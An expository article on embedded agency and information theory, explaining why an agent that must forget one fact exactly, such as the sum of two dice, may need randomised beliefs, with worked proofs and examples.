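# Why discarding information can force randomised beliefs in agents embedded in their environment

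## Embedded agents and why their models leave things out

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People, cats and bacteria are all embedded agents. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a reasoner who stands outside the world, receives information from it through one channel and acts on it through another. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so its model of the world (its map) has to leave things out. In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, noticed that an agent that wants to leave out one particular fact completely, while keeping everything else it can, may have to pick its new beliefs at random.

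### Inside the world and outside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts an agent outside its environment, Alexei, with one inside it, Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, because her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment. Her brain is also made of the same stuff as everything around it.

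AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised as an ideal agent that learns from rewards, is a mathematical counterpart to Alexei. It considers every computable environment, meaning every world that some program could simulate. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so that simple worlds count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that because AIXI itself is not computable, a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class the first one considers. Any guarantee that assumes the true world is in that class then no longer applies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it acts on its environment from outside and nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

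Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines rationality by building an agent much bigger than its world, which Emmy can't be. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI, and they explicitly side with the theorist who studies models that need too much computation to run. They list four features of an embedded agent: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of the environment. These features are connected; for example, a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's inputs and outputs are. The problem with beliefs starts with the agent being smaller than its environment.

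### The size argument

An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and consider every course of action. If it is unsure what the environment is like, it can model every possible version at once. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the same work, Emmy can't straightforwardly do any of this. A complete model of her environment would include a complete model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is.

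The same is true in a toy world of ten on/off switches, three of which make up the agent's memory. The other seven switches have 2^7 = 128 possible arrangements, but the memory has only 2^3 = 8, so whatever rule links the two, some memory state must stand for at least 16 different arrangements of the outside world. A Bayesian reasoner needs more memory than it would take to record the world's actual state, because it assigns probabilities to many candidate worlds and updates them as evidence comes in. Emmy may not have room for even one candidate in full detail.

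So the true world is probably missing from her stock. Realizability is the opposite assumption, that the true world has at least some probability from the start. Without it, a Bayesian learner still has one guarantee, which is that the total loss of its predictions exceeds that of any candidate in the stock by at most a fixed amount, the logarithm of one over that candidate's initial probability. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated, and that it may get the causal structure of the world wrong.

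Wentworth pointed out that the argument does not apply if the world is regular enough for a small map to capture it without loss. For example, if the seven outside switches are always either all on or all off, one switch of memory records them perfectly. He doubted that this helps with real systems, such as the exact configuration of every atom in the streets of New York. In a subtler case, a small agent knows the true physics and the exact starting state of the universe, both of which might be short to write down, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Although its map contains every fact, the agent can't use it to answer most questions.

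The point about Emmy's self-model is also weaker than it looks, because a map can contain a pointer to itself instead of a copy, much as a file can contain its own address. Wentworth left open how far this method can go. The counting argument doesn't depend on the self-model, since the seven switches that don't fit are all outside the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) builds on the same constraint in continual learning, the study of systems that never stop learning. It simulates the agent inside its environment instead of imposing a memory limit by hand. The environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent it contains.

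None of this involves chance yet. A street map leaves out potholes, and a cartographer who redraws it by the same rule will leave out the same ones.

### Measuring what an agent knows

To say how much an agent keeps or loses, one needs a unit. The entropy of a random quantity C, written H(C), is the average number of bits needed to specify it:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible values c. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the guess "heads" is already right most of the time.

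Now suppose Emmy tosses a fair coin out of her own sight, and a friend with poor eyesight, who is right nine times in ten, calls out the result. Before the call her probability for heads is 1/2. That is her prior. If the friend calls heads, it rises to 9/10, her posterior. Whichever side the friend calls, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the call R has given her 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. This quantity is the mutual information,

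I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R),

where H(C|R) is the average entropy left in C for someone who knows R. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. A friend who calls at random leaves Emmy's 1/2 where it was.

Forgetting can be described in the same terms. X is the observation (what the agent has seen and could in principle remember in full), Y is the fact it wants to know nothing about, and S is the memory it keeps in place of X. The agent's beliefs afterwards are the probabilities given S. It has forgotten Y exactly when I(S;Y) = 0, because its beliefs about Y then match the prior for every value of S. A blank memory would meet this condition but retain nothing about X, so the agent's problem is to make I(S;X) as large as possible while keeping I(S;Y) at zero.

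### What a randomised belief is

Under a deterministic rule, the same observation always leads to the same memory, and so to the same beliefs. An agent has a randomised belief if the same observation can lead to different belief states by chance. Randomised belief is easy to confuse with ordinary uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer and then tosses a coin. Her belief about rain is randomised only if the coin settles what she thinks, so that the same reading leaves her 60% confident of rain on heads and 80% on tails. If the reading always leaves her 70% confident, she is uncertain, but chance played no part in forming her belief. The same is true if the reading always leaves her with the whole range from 60% to 80%, which philosophers call an imprecise belief. If she believes 70% and tosses the coin to decide whether to take an umbrella, she randomises her action, but her belief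 stays at 70%.

This is a bad habit as long as she remembers the reading, because the reading supports 70% and the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But suppose she has thrown the reading away and kept only a label, A or B, which the coin helped to choose. Other readings lead to the same two labels with different odds, so 60% and 80% may be exactly the right probabilities for someone who knows only the label. A randomised belief can therefore be a sound posterior, provided the agent has really lost what it saw.

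### Choosing what to keep

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019), Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information while still being able to predict some aspects of the system reliably. A physicist can ignore the individual particles of a gas and predict its pressure very precisely from their number and average energy. The predictions needn't be perfect. If someone says "I'm going to play tennis", a friend can predict a fair amount about their afternoon, even though the word "tennis" is not precisely defined.

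He gave a more everyday example in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10^23), but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. By then he thought that abstractions come mostly from the information that stays relevant at a distance. He also considered the boundary between agent and environment an abstraction, since physics has no such boundary.

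The 2019 post also makes the bolder claim that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. Wentworth offered this as an intuition and said he was not trying to prove it. One commenter recalled game theory results, but did not have the reference to hand, showing that finding a near-optimal abstraction of a game is at least as hard as solving the whole game. If that holds more widely, an agent that needs a good abstraction because it is small may also be unable to find the best one for the same reason.

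In a follow-up of 1 September 2019, which treats a probability as a minimal map, Wentworth worked out how small a good map can be in the simplest case. The agent has data X, which it can summarise in any way, and cares about a single yes/no question q. He showed that the probability P(q|X) keeps all the information in X that bears on q, and that no summary that does this can be smaller.

For the first half, suppose you compute the probability of q from a large data set X, get 0.7, and then lose the data. Your probability should still be 0.7, because that is the right probability for every data set that could have produced that answer. Knowing only the number, you are exactly as uncertain about q as you were with the data, so I(q;P(q|X)) = I(q;X).

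The second half uses a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on X can produce more information about q than X already contains. If a summary g(X) contains as much information about q as X does, then X adds nothing about q once g(X) is known, so P(q|g(X)) = P(q|X). The probability can therefore be computed from the summary, so it can't be larger than the summary.

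The saving can be considerable. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to find out whether it is fair or loaded to land heads three times in four, and the two are equally likely beforehand. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but the probability that the coin is loaded depends only on the number of heads, so it takes just 11 values. Seven heads in any order give odds of 3^7 to 2^10 that the coin is loaded, which is a probability of about 68%.

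A reader objected that this number depends on the prior as well as the data. With a prior of one in ten, the same seven heads would have given 19%. The reader compared the prior to the choice of origin in physics, which is arbitrary but necessary in practice. Wentworth agreed and said he had never meant to get rid of priors. The theorem still holds, because it counts bits under one fixed prior, and a constant takes no bits to specify. The objection is a bigger problem for his interpretation of the theorem. He had suggested that probabilities represent information directly, even where there are no agents with beliefs, but then it is hard to say whose prior is being used.

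Either way, this map is deterministic. The same ten tosses give the same 68% every time.

### Two dice and a claim

The claim about chance comes from the comments under the August post. Demski had suggested that self-reference might call for a different kind of probability from ordinary uncertainty. Wentworth expected a single interpretation to cover both, and he thought discarding information was the key to it. He imagined rolling two dice, looking at them, and then discarding everything he knew about their sum. His new beliefs should preserve as much information about the dice as possible while returning the sum to its prior. He wrote that "optimal performance here requires randomizing my own beliefs."

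In the dice example, the agent specifies what it must discard and wants to keep everything else, whereas with the ten coin tosses it specified the question it cared about and discarded the rest. The post had already proposed randomised predictions for maps whose users respond to them, such as traffic maps, but the dice results don't depend on what anyone believes about them.

One reader replied that they didn't yet see why randomising would help. Wentworth said he had found the example by accident while experimenting with a calculus for excluding information, and promised to write it up. Meanwhile, another commenter posted a first method for forgetting the sum.

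The doubtful reply was reasonable, since an agent that only wants accurate beliefs seems to have no reason to randomise them. If Wentworth was right, that reasoning must fail in some way when an agent forgets, and it should be possible to calculate how many bits randomising saves. It is also unclear whether an agent can forget any fact it chooses in the way the dice example describes, and how much other knowledge it would lose in doing so. Nor is the size argument enough to explain the dice example, because an agent that lacks room must drop something, but not necessarily the sum, or every trace of it. If being embedded gives agents a more general reason to randomise, that reason may have to come from something else, such as a very small memory, not knowing where in the world they are, or a world that responds to their predictions. Wentworth and Demski had been disagreeing about whether the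 randomness in those cases is the same kind as in the dice example.

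## Why randomising normally gains nothing

Randomising normally doesn't help an agent, for a very general reason. Suppose a deck contains 70% blue cards and 30% red ones, and an agent wins a point whenever it guesses the next colour correctly. If it always guesses blue, it is right 70% of the time. If it guesses blue at random 70% of the time, to match the deck, it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it guesses blue with probability q, it is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q. This is linear in q, so the best value is at one end of the range, in this case q = 1.

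The same goes for any mixture of rules. If an agent follows rule r₁ with probability q₁, rule r₂ with probability q₂ and so on, the expected value of the mixture is

V(mixture) = q₁V(r₁) + q₂V(r₂) + …

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so at least one rule in the mixture does as well as the whole mixture. The agent could follow that rule without tossing a coin. If the rules are all equally good, tossing the coin neither helps nor hurts.

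Randomising a belief usually does some harm. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain, a forecast of p has an average score of 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². A forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, while one who tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 80% averages 0.22.

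This argument assumes three things. The agent is free to use each rule in the mixture on its own. The mixture is worth no more than the average value of its rules, which is true when the agent picks one rule and applies it once. And the rest of the world responds only to what the agent actually does, not to the probability that it would have done something else.

### Jaynes, Yudkowsky and a suspicious proof

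The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995), whose *Probability Theory* has a section called "The Folly of Randomization", held as a general principle that for every randomised way of doing something "there is a nonrandomized way that delivers better performance but requires more thought". He also called "randomization", when used to describe shaking an urn before drawing a ball, a euphemism for throwing away relevant information that has become too complicated to handle. He meant this as a criticism, but Wentworth's agent throws away relevant information on purpose.

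Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, quotes Jaynes's principle and agrees with it in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). In an earlier essay he imagined someone trying to open a lock with 160,000 combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 again and again. Entering combinations at random opens the lock after 160,000 attempts on average. But randomising helps only because the original method was worse than chance, and anyone who understands why it was worse can do better still by trying every combination once, in order, which takes about 80,000 attempts on average.

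The 2008 essay considers a harder case, in which there seems to be a proof that randomising helps. A program consults n experts, who each answer yes or no to a series of questions. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, which the program halves after each of that expert's mistakes. The deterministic version gives the answer with more total weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, this version makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n). The randomised version answers yes with a probability equal to yes's share of the total weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the two limits are about 34 and 19.

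Yudkowsky traced the improvement to what each proof assumes about the worst case. The deterministic program's limit on mistakes has to cover an environment that can predict its answers and picks every question to make it fail. The randomised program's proof lets the environment know everything except the coin tosses, and its tighter limit no longer holds if the environment knows those too. A tighter limit also doesn't have to mean fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic program would do better on ordinary problems, as long as some of the experts are better than guesswork, but he reported no test of this.

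Yudkowsky accepted one exception. In rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer opponent who knows how you choose, you should choose at random, because the opponent can beat any method they can predict. He explained that random play makes the opponent's intelligence useless, which is the most you can hope for if your own is already useless. He also quoted a commenter, Nominull, whose one-sentence summary of the argument against randomising allowed for this exception by requiring that the environment not respond to an algorithm's form apart from its output.

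Jaynes's qualification "requires more thought" matters more for an embedded agent than for an ideal one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay mentioned Monte Carlo integration, which estimates the average of a complicated function by sampling it at random points and is often the most efficient method available. Another replied that a regular grid of points might work as well, but could match a pattern in the function and sample only its peaks. There may be an ideal set of points for each function, but finding it could be harder than solving the original problem. So the argument guarantees that a good deterministic rule exists, but a small agent may be unable to find it.

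Even so, the agent doesn't need real randomness. A pseudo-random number generator that always starts from the same seed is a deterministic rule, and an agent with no idea how the seed relates to its problem should expect the same results from the generator as from coin tosses.

### A small memory doesn't need chance

Wentworth's claim was about what an agent keeps in memory. The information in a memory isn't a simple average over rules, so the argument needs a small change. Suppose the memory S has m possible states and the agent uses it once. A rule for filling it is a table of probabilities p(s|x), the chance of storing s after observing x. A deterministic rule's table contains only zeros and ones.

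Now let the agent toss a fair coin T to choose between rule A and rule B, and store whatever that rule prescribes. If it remembered the toss as well, it would know which rule to use in interpreting its memory, and would keep the average of what the two rules keep. Since it remembers only S, it can't have more than that:

I(S;X) ≤ I(S,T;X) = ½I(A) + ½I(B),

where I(A) and I(B) are the numbers of bits about X that the two rules keep. At least one of the rules therefore keeps as much as the mixture.

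For example, an agent sees a lamp that is red, amber or green with equal probability, and has one on/off switch to record the colour. It turns the switch on for red and off for green. Amber has to share a setting with one of the other colours, and the agent could toss a coin to choose which. The table shows how much information the agent keeps for various probabilities of turning the switch on for amber.

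| Chance of "on" for amber | Bits kept about the colour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| ¼ | 0.71 |
| ½ | 0.67 |
| ¾ | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.92 |

If a fair coin decides how the agent treats amber, the switch is on half the time, so its entropy is one bit. But a third of that bit is noise from the coin. The agent does better if it always treats amber as green, or always as red.

The numbers in the table fall and then rise because mutual information is convex in the rule, which means that as one rule gradually changes into another, the information never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. The possible tables p(s|x) form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a cube but usually with more dimensions, whose corners are the deterministic rules. A convex function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may reach the same value at other points too.

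*Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2011) uses this argument for a receiver that must sort noisy signals into a limited number of labels. The labels only have to preserve information about what the sender transmitted, just as an agent may care about one question and not about every detail of X. Some deterministic rule is still optimal, and if the convexity is strict, every optimal rule is deterministic. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018) likewise replaces any random function that has M possible outputs with a deterministic one that keeps at least as much information.

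The way one measures the size of a memory matters. *Entropy-Constrained Maximizing Mutual Information Quantization* (2020) minimises a weighted sum of the label's entropy and the remaining uncertainty, instead of limiting the number of labels. Random rules again do no better than deterministic ones.

Randomising can help, however, when there is a strict ceiling on the memory's entropy. Suppose an agent sees one fair coin toss and its memory may have an entropy of at most half a bit. Recording the toss takes a whole bit, so the only deterministic option is to record nothing. A random rule can record heads with probability one in five when the toss lands heads, and otherwise leave the memory blank. The memory then has an entropy of 0.47 bits and keeps 0.11 bits about the toss. But an agent that sees many tosses can record every second one, which keeps half a bit per toss under the same per-toss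 ceiling without randomising.

A shortage of memory states therefore forces an agent to forget things, but not to randomise. The agent with three switches can't distinguish every arrangement of the seven switches outside it, but it can group the arrangements the same way every time.

### Free evidence never hurts a standard agent

Nothing so far explains why an agent would want to discard a fact it has room for, and a well-known theorem implies that it shouldn't. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who can look at free evidence before deciding never has a lower expected utility than one who decides at once.

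Suppose a friend who is right nine times in ten calls out the colour of the next card in the same deck. The agent should guess whatever the friend calls, and will then be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. If the friend is right only six times in ten, the agent should keep guessing blue, because even after a call of "red" the card is still blue with a probability of 61%. The agent is then right 70% of the time, as before. Useless evidence doesn't make the agent's guesses less accurate, because the agent can ignore it.

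The proof compares an average with a maximum, much like the argument against randomising. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of looking, and let EU(a|e) be the expected utility of act a given result e. An agent that decides now has to choose one act for all the results. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each:

max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a|e) ≤ Σ P(e) max over a of EU(a|e).

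The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still choose the same act whatever it sees.

Good wasn't the first to think of this argument. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with proving it in 1954. Graves also extends the result to uncertain evidence, which shifts an agent's probabilities without making the agent sure of anything.

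In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and sets out what the proof requires. The agent must know that, after looking, it will update its probabilities in the Bayesian way and choose the act with the highest expected utility. The evidence must not affect how good an act is in a given state of the world. The possible results of looking must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Schwarz thinks this last requirement fails in all realistic cases, because someone who learns a fact also learns that they know it, so the possible results leave out worlds in which they remain ignorant.

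### Why an agent would want to forget

The simplest reason to discard evidence is that storing it takes up memory. A small agent may have to drop a harmless old fact to make room for a more useful one, though a lack of room is no reason for exact forgetting.

A better reason to avoid or forget information is that knowing it can change the outcome. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she finds out who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and she will read the biography instead, so she is better off not knowing. If she has already read a plot summary, she would like to forget who the villain is but remember that the book is worth reading. A commenter objected that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. The theorem would then still hold, but the reader would still have a reason to forget.

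Other agents may also respond to what an agent knows, or to what they expect it to know. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about them. Someone else has looked inside and hands you a note naming the box with the dollar. You think the note is 90% reliable. If you don't read it, you can expect to win the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to $0.90.

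You can even lose by looking out of the window, though the weather doesn't affect the payoffs. In one case, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. Schwarz assumes here that you follow causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it causes. At first you think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which was worth only $0.50 by your original probabilities.

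*How to Throw Away Information* (2019), Wentworth's post setting out his calculus for excluding information, has a more direct case of one agent reading another. Two agents play a zero-sum game. The second runs a copy of the first one's program, sees what it does and plays whatever beats it. Wentworth suggested that the first agent could throw away any information about the copy's action that its own action contains, so that running the copy reveals nothing about what the first agent will do. He doubted that this was quite the right rule in general, and left open whether such forgetting can produce the equilibria of game theory with no other source of randomness.

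Wentworth had a further reason, which concerns how an agent reasons about its own choices. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do, which makes it hard to consider what would happen if it did something else. He cited Chris Leong's argument that these hypothetical questions make more sense if the agent first forgets part of what it knows.

### Where the argument fails

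An agent that wants to forget a fact Y completely may be able to use a mixture of rules but not each rule on its own. Each rule may leave some trace of Y, while the traces cancel out in the mixture as a whole. One of those rules still keeps at least as much information about X as the mixture does, but the agent can't use it alone because it leaves a trace of Y.

The condition I(S;Y) = 0 is a set of linear equations in the probabilities p(s|x), so the rules that satisfy it form a flat slice through the polytope of rules. When a plane slices a cube, the corners of the slice are often partway along the cube's edges. Similarly, the slice of permitted rules can have corners where some probabilities are fractions. The most informative rule is still at a corner, but that corner may be a random rule, as Wentworth claimed for the two dice.

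Randomising can also help when an agent applies the same rule more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. Suppose it has to turn twice, once left and once right, in either order. Any deterministic rule makes it turn the same way both times, so it always fails. If it turns left with probability q each time, independently, it succeeds with probability 2q(1 − q), which is ½ for a fair coin. This is not an average of the deterministic rules' values, which are all zero. The agent has to toss the coin again for each turn, because using one toss for both would only choose between two rules that fail. The best-known problem of this kind concerns an absent-minded driver who can't tell one motorway exit from the next.

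The premise that the world responds only to what you actually do fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows your method. Always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors each lose every time. An equal mixture of the three loses only a third of the time, because the opponent has no good reply to it. The premise can also fail without an opponent. Drivers who see a forecast of heavy traffic may take another road, so the traffic depends on the probability in the forecast.

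## Forgetting the sum of two dice

Wentworth begins his dice example in *How to Throw Away Information* with two coins, because a reader can check every case by hand. The dice work the same way but have more cases.

### Two coins

The agent tosses two fair coins and counts heads as 1 and tails as 0. The outcome X is (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), each with probability 1/4. The sum Y is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The agent wants to forget the sum and keep as much other information as it can.

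Wentworth first assumed that the agent's new beliefs are a function of the outcome. Then (0,0) and (1,1) must lead to the same beliefs, because otherwise the agent could tell a sum of 0 from a sum of 2 by checking its beliefs. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) must also lead to those same beliefs, because if either led to different ones, an agent with those beliefs could conclude that the sum was 1. So all four outcomes lead to the same beliefs, and the agent has forgotten both coins completely.

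This seemed odd to Wentworth, because the outcome carries 2 bits and the sum carries fewer:

H(Y) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Half a bit should be left over. Half the time, the sum is 1, meaning one coin landed heads and the other tails, and it takes one bit to specify which was which.

The agent's beliefs don't have to be a function of the outcome. Suppose the agent stores S = 0 after (0,1) and S = 1 after (1,0), and tosses a third coin to choose S if the first two match. Whatever the sum is, S is then 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so it carries no information about the sum. The agent ends up in one of two belief states.

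| Outcome | Probability if S = 0 | Probability if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,1) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both columns give the three sums their prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each column has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits before the agent saw anything, so the agent has kept 0.5 bits. In effect, S records the first coin if the sum was 1 and is noise otherwise, and the agent can't tell which case applies.

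This rule is an equal mixture of two simple deterministic rules. One stores the value of the first coin, and the other stores the opposite of the second coin. They agree on (0,1) and (1,0) and disagree when the coins match. Each rule alone keeps one bit about the outcome, including half a bit about the sum. If the agent knows that a stored 1 means "the first coin was heads", it can rule out a sum of 0. If it knows that a stored 1 means "the second coin was tails", it can rule out a sum of 2. If it doesn't know which rule produced the 1, it can't rule out either sum. Mixing the rules removes all information about the sum, but it also lowers what the agent keeps about the outcome from 1 bit to 0.5.

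An agent can sometimes forget something about the coins without using randomness. If it only wants to forget whether the sum was odd or even, it can store only the first coin's result, which leaves odd and even equally likely. The agent keeps 1 bit, the 2 bits of the outcome minus the 1 bit it had to lose. Wentworth pointed out that storing the second coin's result works just as well, so the best memory isn't unique. The full sum is harder to forget because a sum of 0 can arise in only one way.

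### No deterministic memory works for the dice

Now the agent rolls a red die and a blue die. The roll (3,5) means a red 3 and a blue 5, so there are 36 equally likely rolls, with 11 possible sums.

A sum of 2 arises only from (1,1). Suppose the agent follows a deterministic rule that stores s after that roll, so its memory is always s when the sum is 2. If the memory is independent of the sum, it has the same distribution for every sum, so the agent stores s after every roll and keeps 0 bits.

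Every obvious feature of the roll that the agent could keep instead of the sum reveals something about the sum. A red 6 rules out every sum below 7, and on average the red die carries 0.69 bits of information about the sum. The difference between the dice carries more, at 1.38 bits. If red is 5 higher than blue, for instance, the roll must be (6,1), so the sum is 7.

Even remembering which die was higher reveals something about the sum, because a tie means the sum was even. The agent can fix this by tossing a coin to break ties. "Red" and "blue" are then equally likely for every sum, since swapping the two dice leaves the sum unchanged. The agent keeps one bit about every roll that isn't a double, or 30/36 ≈ 0.83 bits on average. It uses the coin on only one roll in six, but without the coin it couldn't keep any of this information.

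### The ceiling

The best possible memory keeps more than twice as much. The roll has an entropy of log₂ 36 = 5.170 bits and the sum has an entropy of 3.274 bits, and the agent can keep at most the difference, 1.896 bits. The proof takes three lines:

I(S;X) = I(S;X,Y), because the roll determines the sum;

I(S;X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y) = I(S;X|Y), because the memory is independent of the sum;

I(S;X|Y) ≤ H(X|Y) = H(X) − H(Y) = 1.896 bits.

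Here I(S;X|Y) is the information the memory would give about the roll to someone who already knew the sum. The last line holds because the memory cannot give that person more information about the roll than they still lack.

We can also get the same number by counting the ways each sum can arise. If there are n ways, someone who knows the sum still needs log₂ n bits to identify the roll.

| Ways to make the sum (n) | Sums | Number of rolls | Bits still needed (log₂ n) |
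|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 10 | 6 | 1.585 |
| 4 | 5, 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 6, 8 | 10 | 2.322 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 2.585 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 68.24 bits over 36 rolls, or 1.896 bits per roll.

The proof also shows that, to reach the ceiling, the memory must reveal nothing about the sum, but the memory and the sum together must determine the roll. Remembering which die was higher fails the second condition, because someone who knows that the sum was 7 and that red was higher still can't tell (4,3) from (6,1).

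The same problem comes up in privacy research. In *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) ask how much data a person can release without revealing anything about a private fact, and they too allow the released data to depend on chance.

### One pair for every sum

Commenter cousin_it proposed the first method to reach the ceiling, in a comment on Wentworth's August post. The agent makes a list with one slot for each of the 11 possible sums. It fills each slot with a random pair of dice values with that sum, then replaces the pair in the slot for the real sum with the pair it rolled. It keeps the list and forgets everything else.

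After a roll of (3,5), the list might look like this.

| Sum | Pair in the slot | Probability of this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1,1) | 1/36 |
| 3 | (2,1) | 2/36 |
| 4 | (3,1) | 3/36 |
| 5 | (4,1) | 4/36 |
| 6 | (4,2) | 5/36 |
| 7 | (2,5) | 6/36 |
| 8 | (3,5) | 5/36 |
| 9 | (4,5) | 4/36 |
| 10 | (6,4) | 3/36 |
| 11 | (6,5) | 2/36 |
| 12 | (6,6) | 1/36 |

The agent knows that one of the 11 pairs is the real roll, but it can't tell that it is (3,5). Each sum has exactly one pair, so the probability of a pair is the probability of its sum, and the last column is the prior for the sum of two dice. The agent's probability for a sum of 8 is therefore 5/36, as it was before the roll.

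Wentworth replied that the agent should store these probabilities along with the pairs. They matter because an agent that treated the 11 pairs as equally likely would raise its probability for a sum of 2 from 1/36 to 1/11, and so would not recover its prior. But cousin_it had assumed that the agent remembers how it makes its lists, so it can work out the probabilities without storing them.

The list carries no information about the sum. Suppose the sum was 8. The agent filled the other ten slots with pairs drawn at random, and the slot for 8 holds the real roll. Because the dice were fair, the real roll was equally likely to be any of the five pairs that add up to 8. The finished list is therefore uniformly random, and the same is true for any other sum.

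Yet the agent has lost only the sum. If it later learns that the sum was 8, it can look in the slot for 8 and find (3,5). The agent has kept the full 1.896 bits. The two-coin rule is the same method on a smaller scale. Sums of 0 and 2 allow only one pair each, so the only choice is which pair goes in the slot for 1, which leaves two possible lists.

The method relies on the roll determining the sum, so that the agent knows which slot to fill. Li and El Gamal (2017) state the general result behind it, the functional representation lemma, in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*.

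### A memory with twelve states

The drawback of the list is its size. Its slots can hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 different pairs, so the number of possible lists is

(1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5)² × 6 = 86,400.

All 86,400 possible lists are equally likely, so storing one takes log₂ 86,400 = 16.4 bits, while storing the roll takes only 5.17 bits. An agent that forgets the sum this way therefore needs about three times as much storage as one that remembers everything, which is strange for an agent that has to leave information out because its storage is limited.

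Most of those 16.4 bits are noise, and the agent can do without nearly all of it. Another commenter suggested keeping the difference between the dice, rescaled to a common range so that it no longer depends on the sum, and this works.

The agent uses an imaginary strip of 60 points, numbered 0 to 59. For each sum, it lists the possible pairs in order of the red die and gives each pair an equal stretch of the strip. Every sum has between one and six possible pairs, and 60 is divisible by each of those numbers. A sum of 8 has five pairs, (2,6), (3,5), (4,4), (5,3) and (6,2), so each gets 12 points. If the roll is (3,5), the second pair in the list, the agent picks one of the points from 12 to 23 at random and stores its number.

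For any given sum, the pairs that produce it are equally likely and have equal stretches, so the stored point is equally likely to be any of the 60 points. The point therefore carries no information about the sum. But anyone who knows both the point and the sum can recover the roll by finding which pair's stretch contains the point.

The agent doesn't need to store the exact point either. Points 15 and 16, for example, always fall in the same stretch as each other, whether the strip is in one, two, three, four, five or six equal parts. It is enough to cut the strip everywhere that any of these divisions has a boundary. Treating the strip as an interval from 0 to 1, the cuts are at

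1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

Eleven cuts make 12 pieces, whose lengths in sixtieths are 10, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 6, 4, 5, 3, 2 and 10. The agent remembers only which piece its point fell in. This takes 3.40 bits on average, slightly less than the log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits it would take if the pieces were equally likely.

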